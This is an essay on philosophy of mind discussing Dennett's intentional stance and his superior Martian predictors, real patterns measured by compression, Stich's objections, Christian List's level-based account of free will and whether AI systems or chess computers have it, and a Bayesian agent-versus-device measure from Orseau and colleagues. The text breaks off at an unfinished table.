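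*Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, part of a longer paper on how an ideal scientist might come to ascribe goals, contains a better objection. An Earthling sees nothing on a rugged slope where a rock could get stuck, and predicts that a rolling rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian that can only calculate forwards from the exact shapes of the rock and the slope would find this prediction as miraculous as the one about the car, even though the rock has no beliefs. The Martian is puzzled only because Dennett has restricted how it can reason. If the Martian could also work out what must happen between a known start and a known end, the rock would no longer puzzle it, and it still wouldn't need the idea of a goal.

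The objection succeeds against the contest as Dennett described it. A mind that can only calculate forwards would miss large-scale regularities in rocks as well as in people, so its amazement isn't evidence of anything special about agency. But people respond to obstacles differently from rocks. The rock will stop if someone builds a wall across the slope, whereas the caller will take another road if the police close the first one. A Martian that understood rocks perfectly well would still have to learn this about people.

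### The Martians' view of themselves

Dennett admitted that his contest had a flaw. A Martian that bets against an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as something that has beliefs and wants to win, so it could hardly fail to see Mrs Gardner the same way. He suggested that the Earthling might learn the Martians' language, which they transmit by X-rays, and pretend to be a Martian.

He thought the flaw also showed that an intelligent being can't take only the physical stance towards itself. If the Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they must think of themselves as having beliefs and desires. They might fail to recognise people as agents, but they would still have the concept of an agent.

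Dennett considered whether there could be intelligent beings that never observe, predict or communicate. He allowed that such things might exist, and might be marvellous and invulnerable, but saw no reason to call them intelligent. His point concerns more than the use of a word, because the relative view needs an observer for whom people are not agents. A device that computed the positions of particles and never judged anything would make no judgment about people that could conflict with ours.

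However, the Martians could have the concept of an agent without applying it to people, just as engineers have it and mostly don't apply it to thermostats. Dennett therefore needed a reason to think the Martians would be overlooking something, and for that he had to explain what makes a pattern real.

### Describing 900 dots

He gave one ten years later in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which shows six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same simple program produced them all. It printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black bars, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also made random errors, few in some pictures and many in others, and in the last one no trace of the bars was visible.

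Dennett tested whether the bars are really there in a spoiled picture by asking how much information it would take to send someone an exact copy. The sender can always list the colour of every dot in order, which takes 900 bits, and Dennett called this list the bit map. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than such a list. Dennett concluded that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

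To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that stating the bar-code rule takes 50 bits and stating how many dots break it takes another 10. The sender can identify any one of the 900 dots with a 10-bit number. If nine dots are wrong, the whole message takes 50 + 10 + (9 × 10) = 150 bits, a sixth of the length of the bit map. If 225 dots are wrong, identifying each one separately takes far more than the bit map's 900 bits. But the sender and receiver could agree beforehand on a numbered catalogue of every possible set of 225 dots, and the sender could then give just the number of the right set.

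| Wrong dots | Bits needed to list each wrong dot | Bits needed with the catalogue | Bits in the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 | about 130 | 900 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 | about 785 | 900 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 | about 955 | 900 |

The bar code is still real by Dennett's test when a quarter of the dots are wrong, even for a sender who has never thought of using a catalogue and so can't send anything shorter than the bit map. It stops being real when half the dots are wrong, because neither method then gives a shorter description than the bit map.

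Often people don't need an exact copy. The description "bar code with 1% errors" takes about 60 bits, and someone who uses it to bet on the colour of a dot will win 99 times out of 100. With 25% errors, she will still win three times out of four. The number of errors she can tolerate depends on what she uses the description for, although her purpose doesn't change how many errors it has.

Dennett stressed that observers differ greatly in the patterns they can see. The same 900 dots would look like nonsense to most people if converted into a string of hexadecimal digits. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. He held that a pattern is there even when some observers can't see it.

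He then turned to a world that an observer can predict perfectly. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. Anyone patient enough to apply this rule can be a Laplacean predictor. Some configurations behave like computers and could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that one configuration, which contains a general-purpose computer and can copy itself, would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells.

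To predict a chess-playing configuration of that size from the rule alone, an observer would have to follow all those cells through perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess would need little more than the position on the board, which takes 256 bits to record, at four bits for each of the 64 squares. With this and some skill at chess, she could often guess the next move. A Martian could do the longer calculation effortlessly and without mistakes, but the shorter method would exist even if the Martian never used it.

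### The lectern again

The hardest objection to Dennett comes from his own example of the lectern. He said the lectern isn't a believer because the intentional stance doesn't help people predict anything about it that they couldn't already predict. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* points out that the Martians can already predict people as well as they need to, so the stance doesn't help them with Mrs Gardner either. By Dennett's test, she is therefore a believer for her neighbours but not for the Martians.

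Dennett's distinction between using the intentional stance and succeeding with it doesn't solve this problem. The stance would succeed if the Martians took it towards people, but it would also succeed with the lectern, since it would correctly predict that the lectern stays put. If success is enough, the lectern is a believer. If the stance must also add to what the observer can already predict, then whether something is a believer depends on the observer, which Dennett denied.

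*Real Patterns* suggests an answer to this problem, although Dennett didn't use it for this purpose. The test of a pattern can compare descriptions with each other instead of with what an observer already knows. "It wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world" is much shorter than a bit map listing the lectern's position at every moment, but that isn't enough, because "it stays where it is" is shorter still and predicts just as well. So talk of the lectern's beliefs adds nothing for anyone, including the Martians. For the man on the telephone, no known description that leaves out beliefs and desires predicts as much and is nearly as short. The Martians' description of him is more accurate but immensely longer, even if their memory and speed make the length unimportant to them.

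A drawback of this repair is that thermostats would no longer count as believers, whereas Dennett was happy to count them as believers of the lowest kind. They fail the comparative test because "it turns the boiler on when the room is cold" is at least as short as any account of what a thermostat thinks. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* recommends a similar restriction, the "unity condition", which allows intentional concepts only where they bring together otherwise disparate episodes, and so also excludes thermostats. The broker's case meets this condition, since the letter, the call and the nod have little in common except the information they give him.

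*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* also objects that Dennett's definitions are circular. He defined the intentional stance as treating something as having beliefs and desires, then defined having beliefs as being predictable from the intentional stance. A mind without the concept of belief couldn't learn it from these definitions. If Dennett is right about the Martians, they have the concept from their own case, so the circularity wouldn't prevent them from applying it to people. But it means he had not explained belief in terms that a physicist would accept as basic.

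### Whether the Martians could find the pattern

Much now depends on whether the Martians can do more than predict, and can also work out which changes to the broker's body would have left the market the same.

Suppose the cleverer observers can rerun their calculation with changes. They could try a different finger, voice and broker, and find that nothing changed on the market. They could try an order for 50,000 shares and find that prices moved. They could also vary what reaches the broker, and find that many physically different messages lead to the same order. They would then know everything that people mean when they say that he wanted to buy 500 shares for his client. They might use another word for this pattern, but they would not disagree with us about the broker.

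Now suppose the cleverer observers can calculate the one future that will actually happen, but not what would have happened if something had been different. Then the broker's colleagues know truths about him that these observers don't. The observers would be like a person who had memorised every move of a chess game, including those still to come, but couldn't say what either player would have done if the other had moved a different piece. Their ignorance would not make the broker any less of an agent.

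Neither possibility makes agency relative to the observer in the way Nozick's objection requires. If the Martians find the pattern, they agree with us that the broker is an agent, and if they don't, they have missed something. He could be an agent for us and not for them, with no further truth about it, only if they could fail to recognise him as one without being ignorant of anything.

A defender of the relative view could reply that the Martians might be able to find the pattern but have no reason to look. There are endless ways to group the broker's possible movements, such as by whether they leave his left shoe further north than his right. The defender would say that people pick out "ordering 500 shares" only because they care about shares.

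Interests affect which groupings people bother with. But someone who knows that the broker has placed an order can predict what the exchange, the client and the firm's accountants will do, while she can predict almost nothing from the position of his shoes. The Martians could discover this difference without caring about money. Some philosophers go further and argue that a good explanation of the market needs groupings like "placing an order".

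### Two equally good accounts of Ella

Dennett did leave one choice to the observer. In *Real Patterns*, he imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts predict what she does well but imperfectly. The accounts usually agree, but Brown's predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't.

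Dennett thought that even if Ella does kill herself, Brown need not have understood her better than Jones did. Jones had always expected some errors and can count this as one of them, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that she will order lobster instead of steak. When their predictions differ, each might be right about as often as the other. Their two accounts could remain equally brief and reliable in the long run, and Dennett held that no deeper fact would then settle which described Ella's real beliefs. The observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

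This dependence on the observer is real, and the example shows that it could concern something serious. But it has nothing to do with intelligence, since Brown and Jones may be equally clever and both treat Ella as an agent. The choice of account may partly determine which beliefs she has, but not whether she is the kind of thing that has beliefs.

A Martian could also predict from her physical state what she was going to do, which would give it an advantage over both of them. Dennett accepted that predictions from physics are better than those from the intentional stance whenever someone can make them. He never claimed that the Martians would predict people less well than we do.

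### Stich's criticism and the dispute over realism

Some philosophers doubted that Dennett was entitled to call belief objective. The American philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an older essay reprinted in his collected papers, quotes an early statement of Dennett's that the success of the intentional stance is a practical matter, which people can settle without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Dennett had also called beliefs "abstracta", useful constructs for calculating what someone will do, rather than things inside the person that cause her behaviour. Stich objected to this and to the assumption that agents are rational.

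Someone using the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people often do something else. Stich's example is a boy with a lemonade stand who gives a customer the wrong change. The customer will assume that he isn't yet very good at sums. If she assumed instead that he was perfectly rational, she would have to suppose that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat her. Stich argued that a theory of ideally rational agents has no room for the first explanation, although people explain each other's behavior this way all the time.

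Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings and complained that Dennett moved between them. In some places, Dennett held that when a prediction fails, people look for missing information or unusual goals before they question someone's rationality, and that there is no coherent way to describe a person whose beliefs contradict each other. Elsewhere he granted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about human failings, but insisted that they add these corrections to a basic assumption of rationality. Stich preferred the second reply but saw no need for the assumption. *True Believers* takes a position that fits neither reply exactly. It holds that when people deceive themselves or have contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and that if so, this is itself an objective fact.

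Stich's other objection also used Martians. In a 1980 reply to him, Dennett had written that hardly any discovery in psychology could show that people are not believers or moral agents. He allowed a few exceptions from science fiction, such as finding that some "people" are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asked why this should matter to Dennett, since we could predict the puppets from the intentional stance as well as we predict anyone, and so by Dennett's definition they would still be believers. If we would still refuse to count them as moral agents, our idea of an agent must concern what goes on inside it as well as how it behaves. Stich called this a hunch and admitted he had little argument for it.

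Someone who accepts the account of the broker has a partial answer. If an observer changed what the operators wanted and left the puppet alone, the puppet's behaviour would change. If she damaged its brain but spared the receiver, its behaviour might stay the same. The pattern would be real, but it would belong to the operators. This answer partly agrees with Stich, because it locates the agent by looking at causes. It also favours the cleverer observer, who would see the signals at once, while people might talk to a puppet for years without suspecting anything.

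Stich's own theory gives the observer a different role. He proposed that when we say someone believes it is raining, we mean that person is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining". These states are real causes of behaviour, and if the brain contained none, there would be no beliefs. But because we compare others with ourselves, we can't easily say what a very different mind believes. On this theory, the Martians might be unable to put our beliefs into their terms because they are unlike us, and being cleverer wouldn't necessarily help.

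In *Real Patterns*, Dennett was partly trying to avoid a yes-or-no answer to whether beliefs exist. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic had objected to the comparison because centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another because they are perfectly real. Dennett arranged his colleagues by how real they took beliefs to be.

- Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, and that the pattern in behaviour is a blurred copy of a cleaner one inside.
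- Donald Davidson accepted that the pattern is real but compared rival accounts of someone's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never truly disagree.
- Dennett also accepted the pattern, but thought that rival accounts could disagree, as they do about Ella.
- Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
- Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would give up the idea of belief.

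Dennett argued against Rorty that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but people have become rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He argued against Churchland that a more accurate theory of the brain might be too unwieldy to replace talk of beliefs. If Churchland turned out to be right, the comparative test would count against beliefs for everyone, not only for Martians. When asked whether his own view was realism or instrumentalism, Dennett said it was clearer than either label and left the question to anyone who still found the labels helpful.

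Some sympathetic readers think that Dennett made agency depend on the observer. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an online summary of Dennett written with AI safety in mind, jbkjr says that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. On this reading, the objective fact is how well the intentional stance models the thing's behaviour from a given observer's point of view. Once someone understands a system well enough to predict it better without the stance, it stops looking like an agent. jbkjr concludes from Dennett's Martians that having intentions is "somewhat observer-relative", but Dennett introduced them to resist that conclusion.

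His text gives this reading some support, since the lectern test refers to what "we" could already predict. But *Grokking the Intentional Stance* says in a note that the same is true of trees. Both "agent" and "tree" are ways of encoding patterns that exist objectively, and how well an encoding compresses or predicts the data is "not at all subjective". In a comment on jbkjr's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley extended the claim to every statement that one thing is another. If so, the Martians give no special reason to doubt that people are agents. They could predict a forest particle by particle without thinking about trees, and few people would conclude from this that trees exist only for observers who can't do the physics.

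## The view that free will belongs to a level of description

Even if the Martians ought to see people as agents, they could still deny that anyone has free will. They can calculate the one future that will happen, which seems to leave nobody with an alternative. Many philosophers now reply that determinism and free will belong to different levels of description, as Menges (2021) notes in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*. A level of description is a choice of how finely to distinguish a system's states. Someone can describe the same woman as a collection of particles, a network of neurons or a person with intentions. On this view, determinism at the level of her particles doesn't rule out free will at the level of her intentions. The philosopher Christian List has developed the idea in most detail.

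### Three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a system has free will if and only if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives, and can control what it does.

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action that it could take.
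- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

The conditions match distinctions judges already make. A judge holds someone responsible for a crime he planned, but not for harm he did while sleepwalking. She doesn't ask whether he could have broken the laws of nature, or whether he controlled everything that formed his character, because nobody could pass either test.

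Sceptics reply that physics contains no intentions or choices. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List compares them to someone who denies that unemployment exists because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. He thinks we should look for unemployment in economics and for free will in the sciences of human behaviour. His first premise is that our best explanations of human behaviour have to treat people as agents who choose, and that this idea is compatible with the rest of science. His second is that if our best explanations of something require a property, and the property is compatible with the rest of science, we may take it to be real, at least provisionally. Physicists believe in fields and biologists in ecosystems for the same kind of reason.

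He illustrates the first premise with two taxi drivers. One takes him to Victoria Station one day, and the other takes him to King's Cross the next. As with the messages to Dennett's stockbroker, it is hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but easy in terms of intentions. Each driver understood where his passenger wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

### How an intention can be a cause

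Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her brain state seems to be enough to explain the movement, which leaves nothing for her intention to do. List answers with a definition of causes as difference-makers. On this definition, her intention caused her to raise her arm if two counterfactuals, statements about what would happen in other circumstances, are true:

1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
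2. If she had the intention in other similar circumstances, she would raise her arm in those too.

Her exact brain state usually fails the test that her intention passes, because it is too specific to be what made the difference. If one neuron had fired a moment later, her brain state would have been slightly different, but she would still have intended to vote yes and her arm would still have gone up. List and Peter Menzies call this "realization-insensitivity", meaning that the action depends on her having the intention and hardly at all on how her brain realises it.

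List applies the same definition to experiments by Benjamin Libet, who detected preparatory brain activity before his subjects were aware of intending to move. Subjects could still call off the movement after this activity had begun, so List doubts that the activity was a difference-making cause of the movement.

A superior predictor could still use the exact brain state to foresee the vote. To predict the movement, it only has to know something sufficient for it, while the first counterfactual requires that the movement would not have happened without its cause. The predictor could therefore correctly predict everything the committee member will do without identifying the causes in List's sense.

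### Wine or water

The condition of alternative possibilities is the hardest to reconcile with determinism. Classical compatibilists say an agent could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she preferred to. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) rejects this test as too easy to meet. Someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically unable even to try anything else. Most people would deny that he is able to act otherwise, though it can still be true that he would succeed if he tried. List requires that it be possible, without any "if", for a free agent to do something else.

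List thinks a person's choices can branch in a deterministic world, as Rovelli's macroscopic histories could, and a small model shows how. A diner is about to order a drink, and her brain and surroundings are in one of two fine-grained states, *s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>2</sub>. Each has one fixed successor, so *s*<sub>1</sub> always leads to her ordering wine and *s*<sub>2</sub> to her ordering water. Psychologists don't distinguish the two states and call both "deciding". An outcome is possible at a given level if the laws allow at least one history that passes through her present state, as described at that level, and leads to that outcome.

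| Description of her present state | Histories that fit it | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub> → orders wine | Wine |
| *s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> → orders water | Water |
| "Deciding" | Both of the above | Wine or water |

The fine level is deterministic and the coarse level isn't, although both describe the same diner under the same laws. List's own, larger model follows a system through six moments and groups up to three fine states into each coarse one. Its coarse histories branch wherever they start. He adds that the reverse can happen. If it is a matter of chance which of two arrangements of molecules comes next, but both amount to a waiter arriving, the fine level is undetermined and the coarse level is determined.

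Now suppose an observer can tell *s*<sub>1</sub> from *s*<sub>2</sub>. On Monday she sees that the diner is in *s*<sub>1</sub> and writes down "wine" before the waiter arrives. On Tuesday she sees *s*<sub>2</sub> and writes down "water". Each state she sees allows only one order. But she can also group the two states together, as psychologists do, and then agree that "deciding" leaves both orders open. She and the psychologists accept every line of the table. They could disagree only about which line to use when someone asks whether the diner could have ordered water on Monday.

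### Whether the possibilities are only ignorance

The most common objection to List is that the two outcomes seem open only to people who don't know the diner's exact physical state. Jesús Zamora made this objection in a comment on List's 2019 Brains Blog post, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argued that even a record of the temperature, pressure and wind over every square metre of the earth wouldn't settle whether it will rain in a certain place tomorrow. He concluded that the meteorological description is incomplete, not that the atmosphere has several real futures.

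List has three replies. He thinks we should accept as real whatever each science needs, and that it would be a double standard to take possibility literally in chemistry or biology but not in psychology. He also points out that indeterminism at the coarse level means only that the coarse state doesn't fix what follows. The objection that the fine state does fix it just repeats that the fine level is deterministic, which he has already granted. Finally, he and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could have endless levels, each finer than the last, with determinism at every even-numbered level and indeterminism at every odd-numbered one. Such a world has no bottom level that could settle whether it is deterministic overall.

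The example of endless levels matters less if the question is about a superior predictor, because a mind that knew the state of that world at any even-numbered level could still predict everything at that level and every coarser one.

The reply from the definition is correct but proves little. "Deciding" does leave two orders open, whatever anyone knows. But in Laplace's example of the three urns, "one of the three holds black balls" leaves three possibilities open, even if someone has looked inside, and nobody concludes that the black balls could have been in any of the three. Coarse descriptions always leave things open, just as saying only that a thermostat is hanging on a wall leaves open whether it is about to start the boiler. So the table shows only that the diner's having a choice is consistent with determinism, and List doesn't claim more for it. His claim that she really has a choice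 depends on his argument from the sciences of behaviour.

Several critics doubt that List has shown even that physical determinism is consistent with an agent's ability to do otherwise. List allowed that a proof that they are inconsistent would refute him. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, claims to have given one, using a simple probabilistic model built on assumptions to which List is committed. *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, whose title is List's name for his position, uses an example called the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information does bear on what an agent can do. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on the hypothetical kind of possibility he rejected.

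The diner example shows why Peck is suspicious. The diner was in *s*<sub>1</sub> on Monday, and no lawful history leads from *s*<sub>1</sub> to water. She would have ordered water if she had been in *s*<sub>2</sub>, but this is another conditional. List would answer that "could she have ordered water?" is a question about a person, and that *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are not terms for describing people.

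This dispute stems from an older one about what to hold fixed. Compatibilists who say that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise usually have to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws are. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers find both denials unacceptable. List holds the laws fixed, along with the past as psychologists would describe it, but lets the past's finer details vary. An incompatibilist will object that those details were part of the past too. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, considers List's appeal to an agent's level questionable but defends compatibilism in a related way, arguing that people mean different things by "possible" in different contexts, and that determinism may rule out one kind of possibility while free will needs another.

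### Choices that friends can predict

List doesn't like alcohol and always orders something else at restaurants. His friends can predict this because he chooses for reasons they understand, but he maintains that he makes a real choice each time and could have ordered wine. He therefore rejects the idea that free will requires unpredictability, including for machines.

His example does not fit the model neatly. A good psychological description of List would include his dislike of alcohol. If every fine state that matches this fuller description leads to his ordering water, only one outcome is possible at the coarse level too, and by the model's definition he could not have ordered wine. List avoids this result by equating what is possible for an agent with the options the agent has. Theories of choice distinguish the options a person has from the one she will take, and anyone who can read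 the menu and pay the bill has the option of wine, even if she will never order it.

This answer creates a problem for List, because he also accepts that people would lack the kind of free will he defends if our best theories of human behaviour came to describe human psychology as deterministic. A theory on which people's beliefs and desires fixed every choice would closely resemble his friends' knowledge of his drinking habits, extended to the rest of his life. Either such a theory would still include wine among his options, in which case it is hard to see why it should refute him, or his predictable orders are already a small part of the evidence that would refute him. A superior predictor that worked from psychology would therefore threaten List's view more than one that worked from physics.

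Gideon Rosen raised a different doubt, that the sciences of behaviour may need only the options people think they have, even if just one of them is ever real. List replies that decision theorists have a term, "consideration sets", for the options a person attends to, which they would hardly need unless they believed she had others. This shows that the options aren't all in the diner's imagination, but not that a theorist who knew her fine state would still list them.

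Other critics object that if the diner's whole psychological state was compatible with ordering either wine or water, her ordering wine seems to be a matter of luck, and she hardly deserves credit or blame for it. Alfred Mele and Gregg Caruso pressed this objection, and a reader of The Brains Blog wondered how indeterminism could make a choice any more the agent's own. List answers that having two options is not the same as picking between them at random. In his view, the diner is responsible if she endorsed ordering wine and chose on that basis, if she could have ordered something else, and if her intention made the difference to what she did. These conditions can all be true together, and they connect her order to her intention. But critics can still ask why she formed that intention and not the other, since by hypothesis nothing in her earlier psychology settled it.

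### The verdict on the chess computer

List thinks it would be an "over-interpretation" to say that a chess computer has free will, even though it might seem to meet his conditions. The computer evaluates the legal moves and plays the one that scores highest on its objective function, the formula it uses to rate moves. It has something like a goal and several options, and its rating of a move makes the difference to whether it plays that move. But we could equally describe the computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. List thinks this description, which involves no choices, explains what the machine does just as adequately. He says much the same about the thermostat.

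List has changed the test behind this verdict. In the draft of late 2024, he wrote that we should not attribute free will to a system unless it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view it as an agent that makes choices. By March 2025 he required only that viewing it this way be "explanatorily superior to not doing so", and he asked whether we have "good explanatory reasons" for it. The abstract of the latest version, from August 2025, has the same wording. In the March revision he also added that non-agential explanations of the chess computer and the thermostat are "by some standards simpler". He still held that talk of choice is often indispensable for explaining humans.

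The verdict is more convincing for the thermostat than for the chess computer. A thermostat's rule fits into a short sentence about temperature, but a rule that listed the reply to every chess position would be far too long to write down. In practice, we state the rule by saying that the machine plays the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that someone who needs the objective function to state the rule may not have eliminated the idea of choice. Dennett's chess player and the program's designers were in this situation, since they had to ask which move would be best.

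A superior predictor could write the rule down, or manage without doing so. But the same predictor could have a rule that predicts a person's next movement from the state of her body and surroundings. If a feasible explanation without choices counts against the chess computer, it is hard to see why a similar explanation of our movements should not count against us.

### Indispensable for whom?

The simplest answer is that the sciences of human behaviour can't explain it without referring to choices. Economists assume that shoppers compare products, and political scientists assume that voters compare parties. This answer is closest to List's own argument, and it makes free will as secure as those sciences. He accepts that later science could overturn it. But the Martians may have a science of human behaviour too, and its best explanations may not involve choices. If "our best explanations"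 means the best that humans have, free will depends on who is doing the science. If it means the best that anyone could have, nobody yet knows whether those explanations involve choices.

Relying on the existing sciences also means counting more than people as agents. Economists treat firms as agents that choose whatever makes the most profit, and List concludes that corporations arguably have free will. Computer scientists describe many programs as agents that choose between actions, and List cites their standard textbook when he argues that AI systems have options. It would be awkward to accept this description for other programs but reject it for chess programs.

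List could say instead that some explanations require the idea of choice, however intelligent the person seeking them is. Someone who asks why the diner ordered wine rather than water wants to know what would have made her order water. Someone who asks what the two taxi journeys had in common wants an answer that also covers drivers with different brains and cars. Even a perfect calculation of one person's particles would not answer either question.

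List argues that greater intelligence would not help an observer define mental states in physical terms. Suppose that a mental state can occur in infinitely many physical forms. A critic could define it as "this form, or that form, or the next", and so on without end, and call the result a physical property. List replies that a definition must be finite. A language with finite sentences has only as many expressions as there are whole numbers, but infinitely many physical states can be grouped in more ways than that. Almost all groupings of physical states therefore have no definition in physical language. This limit would apply to a Martian as well as a human physicist, provided the Martian's language also had finite sentences.

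However, the argument is about groupings in general, and beliefs and desires are not random groupings, so they could be among the exceptions. The predictor might also have its own concepts, from neither physics nor our psychology, that sort human behaviour better than ours do. Churchland expected neuroscience to produce concepts like these, and List has not shown that they are impossible.

MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, raises a difficulty based on the indeterminacy of what intentional states are about. If two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires can be equally good, as Dennett thought Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella were, there may be no single fact about which alternatives the person is choosing between.

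With this answer, List would also have to give up his verdict on chess. Someone may ask why a program moved its rook rather than its bishop, or why two programs with different circuits made the same move. The best answer to both questions may be that the rook move saved the queen. The thermostat would still fail, because "the room was cold" explains why any thermostat switches on, whatever it is made of.

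Finally, choices might be indispensable only to observers who can't do the physics. Part of the March 2025 text suggests this, where List writes that an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible". In the draft, its complexity had to "rule out" such explanations, which is a stronger requirement. What is practically infeasible depends on the tools available, so whether a system has free will would depend on the speed of the observer's computers. This is the relative view again, and it fits badly with List's insistence that free will has nothing to do with being unpredictable.

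List's change from "indispensable" to "superior" helps him avoid this, because the predictor's explanation now only has to be worse than ours, not impossible. When he compares explanations that cite goals with those that cite low-level states, he asks which are more empirically adequate, more informative and more parsimonious. As with the broker, our explanation of the diner would be shorter but less accurate than the predictor's, and List doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against brevity.

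The March revision contains another possible way out. List notes that Dennett's approach can seem to put agency "in the eye of the beholder", and suggests treating a good agential explanation as an indicator of a real capacity, not as what defines it. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what her ability consists in. If this is right, the predictor's success doesn't count against our agency, because we have the capacity even though the predictor doesn't need the evidence we rely on.

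However, the comparison weakens the case against the chess computer. Many people without a licence can drive, and likewise a system could have free will even if nobody needed the idea to explain what it does. To rule the chess computer out, List would have to say which capacity it lacks, and as his three conditions are worded, it seems to have a little of each. He does say that attributing free will to it would imply richer cognitive capacities than it plausibly has. That is reasonable for a machine that can only play chess, but it is a claim about the machine, and it would be as true for a superior predictor as for us.

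### Agents without free will

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also appeal to levels but do not draw List's conclusion about free will. In a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents, which List quotes, they wrote that whether something is an agent depends on a level of abstraction ("LoA"). Like Dennett's stances, this need not make agency a matter of opinion, because an observer can choose the level but not what is true of the system at that level.

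Floridi and Sanders wanted a concept of agency that artificial systems could satisfy without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They thought free will might require special internal states that only humans, and perhaps "super-human beings", have. But they granted that artificial agents are "already free in the sense of being non-deterministic systems", and that such agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. They added that the agents could have chosen differently, because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

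List reads "non-deterministic" as non-deterministic at the relevant level, and concludes that the two sides are closer than they look. If free will requires no special inner states, Floridi and Sanders grant most of what he asks for. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that this conflates free will with mere functional autonomy, and cites evidence that people credit robots with free will only if they presume that the robots are conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate matter, since on his definition a being could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without ever choosing. He also holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

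## Measures of agency that depend on the observer

List did not say how to weigh the accuracy of a predictor's explanation against the brevity of ours. Some computer scientists have tried to settle such questions by calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate the probability that something is an agent from how it moves. They called their definition of agency relative because this probability depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently she can use each kind of explanation. The observer in their experiments was a computer program, so anyone can change it and calculate how the probability changes.

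### Scoring a path

Orseau and colleagues used two kinds of description, modelled on Dennett's physical and intentional stances. Describing something as a device means giving a rule that takes its inputs to its outputs, while describing it as an agent means stating a goal and working out what would achieve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. One part of the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. It is still easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes six words, while the device description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

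The experiments used a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter moved a triangle around the grid one square at a time, and the program evaluated the triangle by its path.

1. The program first scores the path as the work of a device, whose next move may depend only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of square make 24 situations, and there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup>, fixed rules that assign a move to each. The program averages over all of these and over less reliable versions of them. In practice, this means that it learns the triangle's habits as it goes. If the triangle has been in a situation *n* times and made a certain move *k* times, the program gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4) the next time.
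2. It then scores the same path as the work of an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, it works out the best moves from every square. It assumes that the agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − *ε* and some other move with probability *ε*. It doesn't know how careful the agent is, so it averages over every *ε* from 0 to 1, and then over the four balloons.
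3. Finally, it applies Bayes' rule. It gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each before it sees the path. If *L*<sub>a</sub> and *L*<sub>d</sub> are the probabilities that the two descriptions gave to the path, the probability that the triangle is an agent is *L*<sub>a</sub>/(*L*<sub>a</sub> + *L*<sub>d</sub>).

These probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues reported their negative natural logarithms. A lower value means that the description predicted the path better. Guessing blindly among four moves adds ln 4, or about 1.39, per step. In an invented example where the triangle takes 20 steps towards a balloon, and each is the only best move, blind guessing would give 27.7 and the agent description at most 4.4. The 4.4 is the sum of ln 4, for not knowing which balloon was the goal, and ln 21, for not knowing how careful the triangle was.

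In one of the real runs, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. This path had a probability of about one in 77 million (*e*<sup>−18.16</sup>) under the device description and about one in 82,000 (*e*<sup>−11.31</sup>) under the agent description. The second probability is about 940 times the first, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Odds from these costs |
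|---|---|---|---|
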